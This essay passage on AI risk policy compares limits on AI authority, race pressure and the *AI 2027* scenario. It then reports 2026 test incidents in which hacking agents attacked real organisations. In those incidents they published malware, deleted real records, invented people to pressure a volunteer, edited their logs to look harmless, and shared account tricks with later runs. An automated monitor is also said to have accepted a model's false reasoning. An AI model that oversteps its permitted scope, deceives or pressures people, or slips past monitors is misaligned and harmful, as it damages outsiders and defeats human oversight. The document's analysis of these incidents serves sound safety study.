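Limits on a system's powers also work when it has few users. The project could let a model read a database but not change it, keep the model off the internet, or require two people to approve any action it takes outside its own computer. Such limits might be easier to enforce in 20 offices than in a million, because inspectors could visit all 20. The two national projects in the table each have 20 users and differ in whether they limit their system's authority. The one that does has about a quarter of the other's risk.

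In August 2027, the president in *AI 2027* asks whether it is completely safe to integrate the AIs into military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. He could have kept the AIs off those networks anyway, which would have reduced the risk even if nobody could tell whether the models were loyal.

But access controls do little to limit influence gained through advice. Agent-5 gains most of its early influence by talking to officials, who then use their own authority to do what it suggests. To limit this influence, the officials would need staff, or perhaps other AI systems, who could check the advice independently. They would also have to be willing to reject recommendations from an adviser that had usually been right. This is harder than physically disconnecting an AI, and a small secret project might have few people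 left who could do it.

### Why a race makes limits hard to keep

An obvious objection is that a race rewards whoever hands authority to AI sooner. For example, two countries might both use AI to defend their networks. One lets its system respond to an attack in five seconds, while the other makes it wait five minutes for an officer's approval. After losing a few power stations, the second country's leaders may decide to drop the approval requirement. The same could happen inside a government if one agency gets results faster than another that insists on checking everything.

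In *AI 2027*, American commanders take humans out of the loop because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons. The scenario's summary adds that the AI does not have to push very hard, because the humans wanted wider deployment anyway.

The strength of the pressure depends on the job. A few seconds can matter a great deal in missile defence or hacking, but much less in designing a submarine or negotiating a treaty, where an extra day for human review does little harm. A government also gains nothing by giving authority sooner to a system that is working against it, and in the race ending both governments lose everything. But leaders are likely to give speed too much weight, because they can see how fast a rival is moving and may not be able to see their own system's goals.

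The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Hegseth's AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which is close to the attitude *AI 2027* predicts. Yet during the war with Iran, according to Central Command, human analysts still verified what the AI had screened. The Pentagon kept some people involved even though it had a fast system, but Iran was hardly a rival in AI, and a war against an equal would be a much harder test of whether it would continue to do so.

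### Models that reached real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 showed that a model can affect outsiders before the public has it. In September, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another model deleted records at a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

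The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

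In the tests, these models had no customers and no authority over anything important. An internet connection and a difficult task were enough to produce the behavior. That supports METR's view that harm can begin before release, and AISI now likewise warns about agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". However, Mythos 5 was not strictly unreleased when AISI tested it, because selected security partners already had access, as Kumari (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

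The British runs also give a small, real example of uses that were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. A calculation that assumed the runs were independent would not have accounted for this.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the kind of takeover in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 plots for months to gain power. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond their assigned exercise and did not try to hide what they had done. The agent in the worst British case was more deceptive, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, but it too was trying to finish its task.

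It is also uncertain how often models would behave like this elsewhere. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the British incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out such attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. All these results come from hacking exercises, and models may act differently when they suspect a test.

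Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as planned. This supports the case for restricting a system's powers. But an ordinary mistake left the computers connected, and although one of the incidents happened in January, Anthropic did not find it until August. A secret project could make the same mistake, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

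Telling the model about the danger worked less well. In October AISI published experiments in which it edited Mythos 5's notes to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, usually reasoning wrongly that the target was simulated. Anthropic also found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident the company had disclosed, because the monitor accepted the same false reasoning. OpenBrain relies on a similar arrangement when it has Agent-3 watch Agent-4.

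Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But a national project of the kind the Harrises propose would use its models to disrupt rival projects from the start. It would instruct the models to attack, probably with the usual hacking safeguards switched off, so the conditions that produced these incidents could become routine.
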